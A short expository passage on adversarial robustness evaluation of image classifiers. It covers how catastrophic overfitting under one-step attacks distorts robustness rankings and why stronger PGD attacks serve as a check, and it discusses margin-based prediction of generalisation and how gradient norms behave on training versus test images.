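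Catastrophic overfitting can make a ranking badly wrong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network had 43.5% accuracy under the one-step attack before it collapsed and 86.7% after, so the collapse seemed to double its robustness, although PGD fooled the collapsed network on every image. A few more steps may not reveal the problem. In Pan's run, the collapsed network had 86% accuracy under three steps of PGD, but ten steps defeated it. A ranking that includes networks trained on one-step examples therefore needs at least one stronger attack as a check.

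One-step distances can also help predict generalisation, a network's accuracy on new images. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, computed these distances at several hidden layers for the training images and used their distribution to predict the difference between training and test accuracy. They first had to divide the distances by the spread of each layer's outputs, because distances in different networks are not on the same scale.

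Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Input-space distances estimated from training images would therefore overstate how far new images are from the boundary. Test accuracy also kept improving late in training while the networks became much more vulnerable to attack, so a longer average distance to the boundary does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.
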